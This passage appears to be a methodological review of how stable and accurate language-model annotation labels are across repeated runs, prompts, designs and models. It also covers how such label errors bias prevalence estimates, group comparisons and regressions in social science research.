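Researchers who don't control the server running a model can still measure how stable the model's labels are by repeating the request or varying it. Where researchers have tried both on the same items, labels have usually changed more when the request was varied than when it was repeated.

### Two runs and ten runs

Suppose a model gives an item label A with probability 0.9 and label B otherwise, and each run is independent. Two runs then agree with probability

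$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82.$$

Ten runs all agree with probability

$$0.9^{10} + 0.1^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

Two studies of the same model could report 82 percent and 35 percent agreement only because the first compared pairs of runs and the second counted the items that received the same label in all ten runs.

The two figures are more informative together. A hypothetical model could always give the same label to 64 percent of the items and label the rest by coin toss, rather than being slightly unstable on every item.

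| | Every item gets its usual label 90% of the time | 64% of items fixed, 36% coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs agree | 82% | 82% |
| Three runs all agree | 73% | 73% |
| Ten runs all agree | 35% | 64% |

With two labels, even three runs can't distinguish these models. If $p$ is the probability of label A, two runs agree with probability $1-2p(1-p)$ and three with probability $1-3p(1-p)$, so both depend only on $p(1-p)$. Ten runs separate the models clearly, which matters to anyone who plans to check the unstable items by hand. After ten runs, the second model leaves 36 percent of the items to check, and for all of them either label is equally likely. The first leaves 65 percent, but for most of those a majority vote would have given the usual label.

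### Early experiments

Reiss (2023), in *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification*, ran one of the first such tests, using GPT-3.5-turbo to sort 234 German website texts into news and not news. Reiss wrote ten versions of the instructions, one adapted from a codebook for human coders and nine much shorter. The model labelled every text with every version ten times at temperature 0.25 and ten times at temperature 1, which took 46,800 requests and cost $152.

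At the lower temperature, Krippendorff's alpha between repeats was over 0.9, above the usual threshold of 0.8. At temperature 1, alpha exceeded the threshold only when Reiss compared majority labels, each taken from five runs. Alpha was then 0.85.

The wording of the instructions mattered more. Two instructions were identical except that one used "classify" and "classification" where the other used "rate" and "rating". Alpha between their labels never exceeded 0.6, even when each label was the majority of ten runs. Majority voting removes most of the randomness, so the remaining disagreement must come mainly from the change in wording. Across all 45 pairs of instructions, alpha for single runs averaged 0.43. Reiss also tried some of the least consistent prompts on the then new GPT-4 and found its answers much more consistent, though not perfectly.

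Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured the variation that remains at temperature 0. They ran five models ten times on each of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with a fixed random seed, and introduced two measures of agreement. TARr@10, the total agreement rate for raw replies, is the share of questions for which all ten replies match character for character. TARa@10 is the share for which all ten parsed answers match, so "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as the same.

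The rates of identical replies and identical answers can differ widely. On a set of navigation puzzles, GPT-4o's replies were identical for 46 percent of the questions, but its answers were identical for 99.6 percent. On college mathematics, it never wrote the same reply all ten times, and its answers matched on only half of the questions. For annotation, the relevant measure is how often the answers match, provided the parser works. Atil and colleagues warn that their parser relied on many hard-coded rules, so some of the apparent changes of answer may be parsing errors.

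On some tasks, accuracy differed by up to 15 percent between the best and worst of the ten identical runs. The paper's abstract also mentions a gap of up to 70 percent. That gap is between two hypothetical runs, one that gets a question right if any of the ten did and one that gets it wrong if any of the ten did.

The college mathematics results also show that repeatability is a poor way to choose a model. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer ten times on 89 percent of the questions, far more often than GPT-4o, but its median accuracy was 38 percent, compared with 69 percent for GPT-4o. However, across all the models and tasks, more accurate models tended to be more stable when the prompt included sample questions with answers.

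Longer replies agreed less from run to run, in both their answers and their wording. This fits the explanation that every extra token is another chance for rounding to change the text. But hard questions may produce both long replies and unstable answers, so the correlation doesn't prove that shortening replies would make them more stable. When the team ran Llama-3-8B on its own machines without the usual speed optimisations, the outputs stopped varying.

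### Which texts are unstable

These models are long out of date. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, used newer ones to study which texts get unstable labels. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a passage from a United Nations speech presents climate change as a security threat. The three researchers each labelled all 1,400 texts independently. Seven models with downloadable weights then labelled each text ten times at temperature 1.

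The same seven models also labelled the texts with 64 versions of the prompt, made by including or leaving out each of six parts, such as the topic definition and the classification rules. If a share $p$ of the prompts leads to the answer "yes" for a text, two prompts drawn at random disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, the same formula as for two runs. The table compares texts on which the three people agreed with texts on which they disagreed. The prompt columns cover only the seven studies in which people agreed most.

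| Model | Label changed in ten runs, people agreed | Label changed in ten runs, people split | Two prompts disagree, people agreed | Two prompts disagree, people split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.2% | 40.6% | 4.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% | 30.8% | 8.4% | 18.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 15.0% | 18.6% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.0% | 6.0% | 3.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1% | 3.3% | 7.2% | 13.7% |
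| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0% | 1.9% | 5.3% | 16.1% |

GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B gave unstable labels clearly more often on the texts that people disagreed about. For the other four models, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Gemma 3 27B gave the same label ten times on 98 percent of the texts that people disagreed about, so a stable label from that model is almost no help in judging whether a text is clear.

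Changing the prompt was a better way to identify texts that people disagreed about. Six of the seven models, including both Gemmas and Qwen2.5 7B, gave significantly less consistent labels on those texts. However, some of the 64 prompts had no classification rules, and a model without the rules will naturally give different labels. Those prompts therefore test the effect of missing information as well as wording.

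The repeated runs also leave out the commercial models that many researchers use. Nakamura and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and others label the same texts for another part of the study, but did not report ten-run results for them.

### High agreement and high accuracy

A few studies report almost perfect repeatability. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), Hasan, Yao and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to score 1,000 essays that people had written after reading news stories about harm to others. The model scored each essay twice at temperature 0. Each time, it rated six emotions, such as compassion and tenderness, from 1 to 7, and the average was the empathy score. Alpha between the two passes was 0.99, and the scores differed by 0.10 points on average.

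Alpha was 0.80 between Llama and GPT-4o, but only 0.27 between Llama and the reference labels. Hasan and colleagues think the reference labels are noisy because the crowd workers who produced them may not have paid attention. To test this, they picked the 20 essays on which the model and the reference labels disagreed most, and showed three co-authors both scores without saying which was which. The majority preferred the model's score for 18 of the 20 essays.

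This is good evidence that the model scores the essays sensibly. But the reference labels came from a questionnaire about the writers' own feelings, and someone who was deeply moved may still write a flat essay. The two models could therefore reach an alpha of 0.99 because both score the empathy in the text, even though the questionnaire measures something else.

Accuracy on a single try can also hide instability. Suppose two models each score about 97 percent on a single run of a test. The first has a 97 percent chance of getting each question right, so over five independent tries it would get only 86 percent of the questions right every time and would miss about one in seven at least once. The second always gets the same 97 percent of the questions right, so repeated tries would not lower its score.

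### Seven models, twelve designs, three runs

Reiter and colleagues measured the effects of repeated runs, task design and model choice in one crossed experiment, which means that every model labelled every tweet under every design. The 12 designs came from three choices that a researcher could reasonably make either way:

- ask about offensive language and hate speech in separate requests, together with offensive language first, or together with hate speech first;
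- send one tweet per request or six;
- ask for a confidence score or not.

Each of the seven models labelled the 3,000 tweets three times under each design, at temperature 1. Out of 756,000 responses, one was unusable.

The median kappas of 0.91 between runs, 0.76 between designs and 0.54 with the human majority conceal large differences between models. These are the averages for each:

| Model | Between runs | Between designs | With human majority |
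|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Llama 4's labels were the most repeatable, but Llama 3.1 70B's agreed more with people's labels despite being far less repeatable. Apart from the smallest model, which did badly on every measure, run-to-run agreement was a poor guide to the results in the other two columns.

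Many studies need only the share of tweets that are offensive or hateful. Errors in individual labels did not cancel out in that share here. The models labelled between 14.5 and 53.0 percent of the same 3,000 tweets as hate speech, depending on the model and design. GPT-5.4 averaged 18.6 percent and GPT-4o-mini 39.8 percent.

The design effects were smaller on average but hard to predict. Sending six tweets per request, which cuts the cost by about three quarters, lowered the share of tweets labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points. It raised the share labelled hate speech in three models and lowered it in four. A correction that works for one model could therefore make another model's labels less accurate.

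### How much uncertainty the setup adds

To put these differences on one scale, Reiter and colleagues calculated a prevalence for each model $m$, design $d$ and run $r$, and fitted

$$\hat p_{mdr} = \mu + \eta_m + \delta_d + \zeta_{md} + \epsilon_{mdr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The term $\eta_m$ is how far model $m$ tends to be above or below it, and $\delta_d$ is the same for design $d$. The term $\zeta_{md}$ allows a design to affect one model differently from the others, and $\epsilon_{mdr}$ covers the differences between runs. The method estimates a variance for each term. One then adds the ordinary sampling variance, $p(1-p)/3{,}000$, which comes from the chance selection of tweets.

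Because the terms are independent, their variances add. For offensive language, the standard deviation is 0.75 percentage points from sampling and 0.36 from repeated runs, for a combined $\sqrt{0.75^2+0.36^2}=0.83$. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the half-width of a 95 percent interval, 1.6 points. The table shows how this half-width grows, in percentage points, as each source of variation is added. Task design in the table includes both $\delta_d$ and $\zeta_{md}$.

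| Sources included | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tweets | ±1.5 | ±1.7 |
| and repeated runs | ±1.6 | ±1.8 |
| and task design | ±11.1 | ±11.4 |
| and choice of model | ±12.8 | ±17.7 |

A researcher who repeats one setup and reports the spread would therefore add a tenth of a point to the interval for offensive language and miss about eleven. Labelling more tweets would barely help, since even an unlimited number would remove only the sampling error and reduce the half-width from 12.8 to 12.7 points. The total variance for offensive language is 76.7 times the sampling variance, so the estimate is only as precise as one from about 39 tweets would be if sampling were the only source of error.

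These intervals apply to a researcher who picks a model and a design at random from the ones tested, which careful researchers don't do. Anyone who compared a few labels with human ones would probably reject Llama 3.1 8B, which has a large influence on the results. Batching lowered the share of tweets it labelled offensive by 20 points, while the effect on the other six models ranged from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 0.3. Without Llama 3.1 8B, the average effect of batching would be about 3.5 points instead of 5.9. Seven models are also too few for a precise estimate of how much models vary in general. The order of the rows is probably more reliable than the exact widths of the intervals, because most models' results changed a lot between designs and very little between runs.

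The experiment leaves out several sources of variation. All 12 designs used the same definitions and basic wording, none asked the model to reason first, and the seven models included no Claude or Gemini models. The team collected all its data within one period, so the results don't cover changes to a model over time.

### Asking the model how sure it is

If a model could say which of its labels were doubtful, a researcher might not need to try several designs. Reiter and colleagues tested this with the six designs that asked for a confidence score. They sorted the labels into ten groups by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with how often its labels matched some other label. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

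$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar c_b - \bar a_b \rvert.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of labels in group $b$, $N$ is the total, $\bar c_b$ is the average confidence and $\bar a_b$ is the share of matches. If a group of labels has an average confidence of 95 percent but only 75 percent of them match, the gap for that group is 0.20. The result depends on what the labels have to match:

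| Labels compared with | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Another run of the same design | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Another design | 0.050 | 0.059 |
| One human annotator | 0.218 | 0.163 |
| The human majority | 0.160 | 0.111 |

The model's stated confidence predicted whether it would give the same label again much better than whether people would agree with that label. The paper describes the confidence scores as closest to the model's repeated outputs, but the error is smallest for other designs, probably because the models repeated their labels even more often than their confidence suggested.

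The paper concludes that confidence scores can't replace a comparison of designs. This seems right for estimates of prevalence, because asking for confidence raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 points. All seven models also gave lower confidence scores when they received six tweets at once, with an average drop of 6.6 points for offensive language. A rule such as "check everything below 90 percent" would therefore select different numbers of tweets in the two formats.

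The scores were, however, more useful for finding doubtful tweets than this conclusion implies. Reiter and colleagues also report the probability that a tweet whose label changed between designs had lower confidence than one whose label did not. This probability would be 0.5 if the scores were useless and 1 if they were perfect. GPT-5.4 reached 0.93 for both offensive language and hate speech, but GPT-4o-mini reached 0.71 for offensive language, so the usefulness of the scores depends heavily on the model.

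### Prompts that mean the same thing

Reiter and colleagues kept the wording fixed, but other researchers have varied it. For *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning, ten formal and ten conversational, and ran them at temperature 0. One task was to sort 500 questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person, a place or a number. Depending on the prompt, accuracy ranged from 55 to 81 percent for GPT-4o mini and from 39 to 76 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o mini did best when told to examine the meaning of the question and identify the expected type of answer, and worst when asked what kind of answer someone asking the question would expect.

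In the other task, the models rated 1,200 political claims on a six-step truthfulness scale from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The average score, which gives partial credit for near misses, hardly changed between prompts. For GPT-4o mini it stayed between 0.755 and 0.770. Liu concludes that a model's stored knowledge makes it "stubborn", so it returns the same wrong answer however the prompt is worded.

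The figures for individual labels don't support this. Depending on which two prompts were compared, the models gave exactly the same rating to only 46 to 71 percent of the claims. GPT-4o mini's average agreement on the question-sorting task was about 71 percent, so its fact-checking labels were no more stable. The average score stayed constant because the changes for the better and for the worse roughly balanced. Only about 30 percent of the ratings matched PolitiFact's exactly.

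Some labelling errors persist even when the prompt changes. In *When LLMs Annotate*, Panahi, Kelleher and Nedumpozhimana (2026) gave six models 750 pairs of Farsi sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They used eight prompts, which differed in language (English or Farsi), in length and in which sentence came first. Accuracy ranged from 61 to 83 percent and was generally higher when the sentences came in their natural order. Every model gave some pairs the same wrong label under all eight prompts. This was more common with the open-weight models Aya-23-35B and Qwen3-30B than with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o.

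Changing the prompt therefore exposes some, but not all, of the errors that repetition misses. An unstable label does not always indicate a bad model. Panahi and colleagues found that many of the pairs with unstable labels were ambiguous or had a wrong reference label.

The largest effects come from strategy research, where Camuffo and colleagues report that small design choices moved results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They repeatedly showed a model the same two business descriptions and asked which business was more likely to succeed. The 85-point difference was between answers given as the startup's founder and answers given as an environmental activist. This is a substantial change to the request, since people in these two roles might reasonably judge a business differently. Rewording the question while keeping its meaning had less effect. Replacing words with synonyms moved the result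 by about 3 points, which could be chance, while rearranging the clauses moved it by 8 to 28 points compared with the other wordings.

Irrelevant information also affected the result. Adding that Peter Thiel or Elon Musk backed one of the businesses moved it by 12 to 13 points compared with adding an unknown name. The choice of model mattered even more, since in 20 tries each, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose A every time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it 15 percent of the time.

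All of these results concern a single pair of descriptions. Repeating the request 20 or 100 times measures precisely what a model does with that pair, which is why the paper's p-values are tiny, but it doesn't show how often other pairs would be as sensitive. This pair may be close to the models' dividing line, where any change has a large effect. Camuffo and colleagues found that GPT-4o's probability of choosing A varied between 0.68 and 0.92 over 100 identical requests. Since it never fell below one half, a model that always chose the more probable label would have returned A each time.

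### Do people vary as much?

A common reply is that human annotators are inconsistent too, and there is good evidence that they are. In the 14 political science studies, alpha between the three researchers ranged from −0.02 for emotive rhetoric to 0.87 for negative campaigning. Nakamura and colleagues found that the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. In the seven studies where people agreed better, their agreement averaged 0.61, and 12 of the 13 models scored between 0.47 and 0.64.

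The codebook was often the cause of low agreement. When the team rewrote the rules for one study, agreement among the three human coders rose from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models came close to that level. Two small models got worse with the new rules, which were longer. A professional team could probably do better than the three coders, because they had no training or practice round and could not discuss difficult cases.

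The human equivalent of a repeated run is one person labelling the same texts again, which tests reliability in a way that agreement between different people does not. Few studies try this. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between the expert's rounds of labels was 0.17 to 0.29, compared with 0.50 to 0.85 for three current models that repeated the task ten times each.

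The comparison favours the models because their runs took place almost back to back, while the expert had months to forget or reconsider. The categories also had names but no definitions, which leaves room for a different interpretation each time. The expert had designed the scheme, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes. Results from one person and three texts can't show how reliable trained coders are in general, but they make it hard to treat perfect self-agreement as the human standard.

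When a model's task is to imitate people, too much consistency is a fault. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares people's survey answers with those of models that simulate respondents. When a question was reworded but kept its meaning, people gave the same answer about 85 percent of the time. One model did so about 90 percent of the time, and the other eight always did. An annotation project does not need to copy human inconsistency, so the models' stability would be an advantage for labelling if the labels were right.

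The direct comparison in Reiter and colleagues is more useful for judging how far variation in human labels excuses variation in model labels. They reanalysed 44,900 ratings people had given the same 3,000 tweets under five versions of the task. None of these versions asked for confidence, so they can be compared fairly only with the six model designs that didn't ask for it either. The table gives the standard deviation of prevalence across versions, in percentage points.

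| | People, five versions | Models, six designs |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Hate speech | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The models were thus 1.4 and 1.9 times as sensitive as the people. These ratios are rough because the versions were not the same for both and there were only five. Asking about offensive language and hate speech together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points, but raised the models' share by 2.7 points when offensive language came first. A pilot with human coders therefore can't show how a model will respond to a change in the task.

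The reply also does not account for how projects organise the work. If five people share the labelling equally and one is too quick to call a tweet offensive, that bias affects a fifth of the labels, and the other annotators may lean the opposite way. A project that uses one model with one prompt applies the same bias to every tweet. Human teams also usually label some items twice, so they can see where annotators disagree, while a single model run gives no second label to compare. Whether a shared bias distorts a study's conclusions depends on how the researcher uses the labels.

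### From opinions to facts

Most of this evidence comes from questions of judgement, such as whether a tweet is offensive or a speech is emotive, where nobody can look up the answer. Reiter and colleagues caution that their estimates may not apply to tasks with a firm correct answer, such as extracting a fact from a document. Under any sensible prompt, for example, a model given a clear photograph of a street will probably report correctly whether it has lamps. Some of the results above support this, including GPT-4o's 99.6 percent agreement on navigation puzzles. But even in sorting questions by the type of answer they need, which leaves little room for opinion, a change of wording moved accuracy by 26 points.

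These experiments barely address another problem with factual tasks, which is that the source may not contain the answer. The closest case is the "neutral" label in the Farsi task, which applies when the first sentence doesn't settle whether the second is true. Four of the six models were least consistent on those pairs. This suggests models are less consistent when the evidence is missing, but it is only a hint, because "neutral" was one of the permitted labels. Usman's customer-support tickets are a harder case because they required a sentiment although nobody had transcribed the call. A model that labelled a ticket "frustrated" on every run and under every prompt would get a perfect consistency score, even with no transcript to support the label.

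## What label errors do to the results built on them

Researchers usually use labels to estimate how common something is, or to test whether two groups differ or one thing predicts another. Labels that are 95 percent accurate can give accurate answers to some of these questions and inaccurate answers to others, depending on which items are mislabeled.

### Estimating how common something is

Suppose a model searches tweets for hate speech. Its sensitivity is the share of hateful tweets that it flags. (This is the medical use of the word and has nothing to do with sensitivity to task design.) Its specificity is the share of harmless tweets that it leaves alone, and one minus the specificity is the false-positive rate. If $\pi$ is the true share of hateful tweets, the model flags a share

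$$q = \mathrm{Se}\,\pi + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-\pi).$$

If 500 of 10,000 tweets are hateful, a model with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent would correctly flag 450 of them and wrongly flag 475 of the 9,500 harmless tweets. The estimated prevalence would be 9.25 percent instead of the true 5 percent, and over half of the flagged tweets would be harmless. The model's accuracy would still be 94.75 percent, slightly below the 95 percent it would get by never flagging anything.

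The size and direction of the error depend on the true rate:

| True rate | Rate in the labels | Share of flagged items that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 85% |
| 5% | 9.25% | 51% |
| 20% | 22% | 18% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 73% | 1% |

With these labels, false alarms and misses cancel only when the true rate is one third. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below that and too low when it is above. If a topic grew from 1 to 20 percent of the news, the labels would show less than a fourfold increase instead of a twentyfold one.

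Labelling more tweets doesn't correct the estimate. With 10,000 tweets, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8.7 to 9.8 percent. With a million, it would be much narrower but still centred on 9.25 percent.

### Comparing groups

If the error rates are the same in two groups, the false positives partly cancel when we subtract one rate from the other:

$$q_A - q_B = (\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)(\pi_A-\pi_B).$$

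For the model above, the first factor is 0.85, so a true difference of 4 points, between 20 and 24 percent, shrinks to 3.4 points. Errors of this kind shrink a difference but do not create one, because the right-hand side is zero when the true rates are equal. Labelling about 46 percent more texts would restore the lost statistical power, but the estimate would still settle at 3.4 points.

Unequal error rates are worse. Take two groups of 2,000 texts, both with a true rate of 20 percent, and keep the sensitivity at 90 percent. If the specificity is 95 percent in the first group and 90 percent in the second, the labels show

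$$0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8 = 22\%, \qquad 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.10 \times 0.8 = 26\%.$$

The standard test for a difference between two shares gives

$$z = \frac{0.26-0.22}{\sqrt{0.24 \times 0.76 \times (1/2000 + 1/2000)}} \approx 3.0,$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.003. A researcher would report a clear difference between two groups that don't differ. With 20,000 texts in each group, $z$ would exceed 9, so more machine labels only make the false finding look more secure.

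Invented values can easily cause unequal errors, because missing information is seldom spread evenly. If one hospital's notes nearly always record whether a patient smokes and another's often leave it out, a model that fills gaps will invent far more values for the second hospital. Comparing their smoking rates would then partly measure differences in how they keep notes.

Run-to-run variation mostly makes results less precise, but it can also bias them. Suppose that 10 percent of the texts in one group and 20 percent in the other are harmless but so ambiguous that the model flags them at random half the time. That adds 5 percentage points to the first group's flag rate and 10 to the second's. If the groups were large, this difference would appear on nearly every run, even though the individual labels on these texts are random.

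### When machine labels can replace careful reading

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, set out the conditions under which economists can use a model's output as data. They ignore how the model works inside and start from the label $V$ that the researcher would assign after reading the text carefully, if time and money were no object. The model assigns $\hat V$ instead, so its error is $\Delta = \hat V - V$. If the researcher regresses the machine labels on some characteristic $W$, such as the party of the politician who sponsored a bill, the coefficient is

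$$\beta = \beta^* + \lambda.$$

Here $\beta^*$ is the coefficient that careful reading would give, and $\lambda$ is the coefficient from a regression of the errors on $W$. The formula has no term for accuracy. In the two-group example, the average error is 2 points in one group and 6 in the other, so $\lambda$ is 4 points, which is the entire apparent difference.

When the label is the explanatory variable, even errors unrelated to anything else cause bias. Suppose a platform's deletion rate is 10 percentage points higher for hateful tweets than for harmless ones, and the researcher has only the labels from the first example. About 49 percent of flagged tweets are hateful, compared with 0.6 percent of unflagged ones, so the difference in deletion rates between flagged and unflagged tweets will be only about 4.8 points. If the errors are also related to deletion for some other reason, the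 estimated difference can be too large or too small.

Ludwig and colleagues prove that machine labels are certain to give the right answer in every dataset and for every such question only if they match careful reading on every text. The condition is this strict because it covers all possible studies. Any single study needs only errors that are unrelated to its own variables. Researchers can't tell from the machine labels alone whether the errors are unrelated, so Ludwig and colleagues insist on a validation sample.

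Drawing on this work, Camuffo and colleagues write that a model with 95 percent accuracy can still cause "arbitrary bias". For yes-or-no labels, the bias has a loose upper limit. If 5 percent of labels are wrong, the measured difference between two groups of equal size can shift by at most 10 percentage points. If one group makes up only a tenth of the texts and contains all the errors, the shift can reach 50 points. High accuracy therefore gives some protection when a study compares large groups, but very little when one group is a small minority.

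Studies that use a model to predict an outcome, such as a share price, from a text must also use test data that does not overlap with the model's training data. Otherwise, the model may recall the answer instead of predicting it. Knowledge from training can also distort labels. A model that has read about a company's collapse might judge an earlier headline about that company more negatively than a reader would have at the time. Duan and Pelger (2026), in *Inference with AI-Generated Covariates*, call this look-ahead bias and list it with hallucination among the errors that depend on the input and can invalidate a result.

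To test whether such errors matter in practice, Ludwig and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, label headlines from 2019 about 6,000 listed companies as good, bad or neutral news. The nine prompts given to each model differed in reply format, assigned role (such as "expert in finance") and whether they asked the model to think step by step. The researchers then regressed each company's share returns over the next one, five and ten days on the labels. The size and sometimes the direction of the estimated effect of good or bad news depended on the model and prompt. The results of a similar exercise with the policy topics of 10,000 congressional bills also varied widely.

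Since every combination labelled the same texts, these exercises show that some of the estimates must be wrong, but not how wrong a typical estimate is. The spread includes estimates from GPT-3.5-turbo, which few people would choose today, and short-term share returns are hard to explain with any labels. But Duan and Pelger also found that results on news sentiment and returns varied substantially with the model and prompt.

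### Why the errors are unlikely to cancel

Label errors average out only if they are what statisticians call classical, meaning that they average zero and are unrelated to the true value or to anything else in the analysis. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement in the Age of AI*, a lecture for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, argue that errors in machine labels are unlikely to be classical. Their reasons include the mix of texts in the training data, the design of the network and the use of categories.

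If a yes-or-no label codes hateful tweets as 1 and harmless ones as 0, a wrong label is always too low for a hateful tweet and too high for a harmless one. The error is therefore always related to the true value, however good the model is. A numeric score doesn't have this particular problem, although it can have all the others.

Dell and Rambachan also compare the present with the 1990s. The difficulty of running regressions had limited how many versions economists could try, until personal computers let them run thousands or even millions on the same data. Economists responded with stricter standards for credible results, such as robustness checks and corrections for multiple tests. Language models have made measurement easier in the same way. A researcher who once had to accept the only available measure of, say, trust can now produce dozens, and has to justify choosing one.

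### Redoing published comparisons with machine labels

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test so far of how often label errors change a study's conclusion. They collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 social science datasets, ranging from the politeness of Wikipedia requests to the topics of party manifestos. Eighteen models labelled the texts at temperature 0 with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

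The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each of which compares two groups of texts. One, for example, is that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For every hypothesis they ran a regression with the human labels, ran it again with each set of machine labels, and checked whether the conclusion was the same at the usual significance threshold of $p = 0.05$. They distinguish four errors:

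- a false positive, where only the machine labels show a significant difference;
- a miss, where only the human labels do;
- a wrong sign, where both show a significant difference but in opposite directions;
- a wrong magnitude, where the direction is right but the size is not.

The table gives the rates for some of the models, in percent. The last column is the average error in the size of the difference, as a percentage of the difference in the human labels. For comparison, the last two rows show baselines that ignore the text, namely random labels and a researcher who always reports "no difference".

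| | Wrong conclusions | False positives | Misses | Wrong signs | Error in magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2 | 26.3 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.6 | 25.7 | 32.4 | 5.0 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.1 | 28.7 | 32.1 | 5.3 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 29.3 | 37.0 | 6.9 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.3 | 25.8 | 59.1 | 15.7 | 77.1 |
| Random labels | 52.6 | 8.0 | 93.0 | 4.3 | – |
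| Always "no difference" | 50 | 0 | 100 | 0 | – |

The best models thus reached the wrong conclusion in about 31 percent of cases. The smallest did so in half, which is no better than always reporting "no difference". Larger models did better mainly because they missed fewer differences. Their false-positive rates were hardly lower, and GPT-4o's was about the same as the smallest Llama model's.

The first column needs some care. It is half the sum of the next three:

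$$\text{wrong conclusions} = \frac{\text{false positives} + \text{misses} + \text{wrong signs}}{2}.$$

False positives are a share of the comparisons in which the human labels show no difference, while misses and wrong signs are a share of those in which they do. The formula gives both sets equal weight, and Baumann and colleagues also weighted all tasks equally. The 31 percent is therefore an average of rates, not the share of the 2,361 hypotheses that came out wrong. The statistics they report for another regression imply a lower figure when every comparison counts equally, about 18 percent of all 1.4 million, even with the smallest models included. That figure mostly reflects two tasks with nearly 50 categories each, which supply most of the comparisons. Neither figure predicts the error rate for a researcher's new question.

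GPT-4o's rate varied widely by task. It was 2 percent for judging jokes from Reddit, 7 percent for sorting congressional bills by topic, and 52 percent for coding a location in essays eleven-year-olds wrote in 1969 about their future lives. There were only 489 essays, and in a small sample a few changed labels can move the p-value a lot. But sample size doesn't explain everything, since the rate was 49 percent for labeling the political leaning of nearly 10,000 news articles.

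### Which conclusions change

Conclusions were least reliable near the significance threshold. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, close to 70 percent of the machine-labelled comparisons were significant. Many of these are hardly errors in the ordinary sense, because a change from $p = 0.06$ to $p = 0.04$ counts as a false positive even though it may reflect only a handful of labels and almost the same estimate. More worryingly, error rates also stayed high far from the threshold.

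A researcher without human labels can't calculate the p-value they would give, but the p-value from machine labels also helps indicate the risk of error. Significant results were most often false, and non-significant results most often missed an effect, when that p-value was near 0.05. Borderline results from machine labels therefore deserve extra suspicion, although even a very small p-value doesn't guarantee that a result is correct.

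Baumann and colleagues also fitted a model to find out what predicts a wrong conclusion. Of the variance it explained, 57 percent came from whether there was a significant difference to find, 21 percent from the task, 10 percent from the distance to the threshold, and 8 percent from the labelling performance. The two features of the prompt, whether it included examples and how detailed it was, together explained about 0.1 percent.

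Prompts still matter. The whole statistical model explained only 15 percent of the variance, so these are shares of a small total. It also held labelling performance constant, which removes any benefit a better prompt brings by improving the labels, and it did not include the prompt's exact wording. For the same language model, the best and worst prompts differed in performance by more than 10 percentage points on average, and Reiter and colleagues found that task design could shift a prevalence estimate by about as much.

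Good performance lowered the risk but didn't remove it. In the paper's most striking example, a task on the same childhood essays, some setups had an F1 score of 93 percent and still reached the wrong conclusion half the time. These setups may have put every essay in the same category. If about 95 percent of the essays belong to that category, this would give an F1 score of 93 percent in the weighted version that the team used. The labels would also never show a difference between groups, which would make the error rate exactly 50 percent.

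For several tasks, the models did worse than a simulation with the same F1 score and errors placed at random. This comparison is better evidence that the errors are systematic, because the labels are of equal quality. The result fits the algebra above, in which errors do the most damage when they are spread unevenly across the groups.

Baumann and colleagues report that human agreement did not predict the risk, so even tasks on which people agree perfectly can go wrong. Their data provide little evidence about whether tasks that people find easy are also safe for models, because the team had removed texts on which annotators disagreed. As a result, most of the tasks with a known agreement score had a perfect one, and only five had a lower score.

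### Choosing a conclusion in advance

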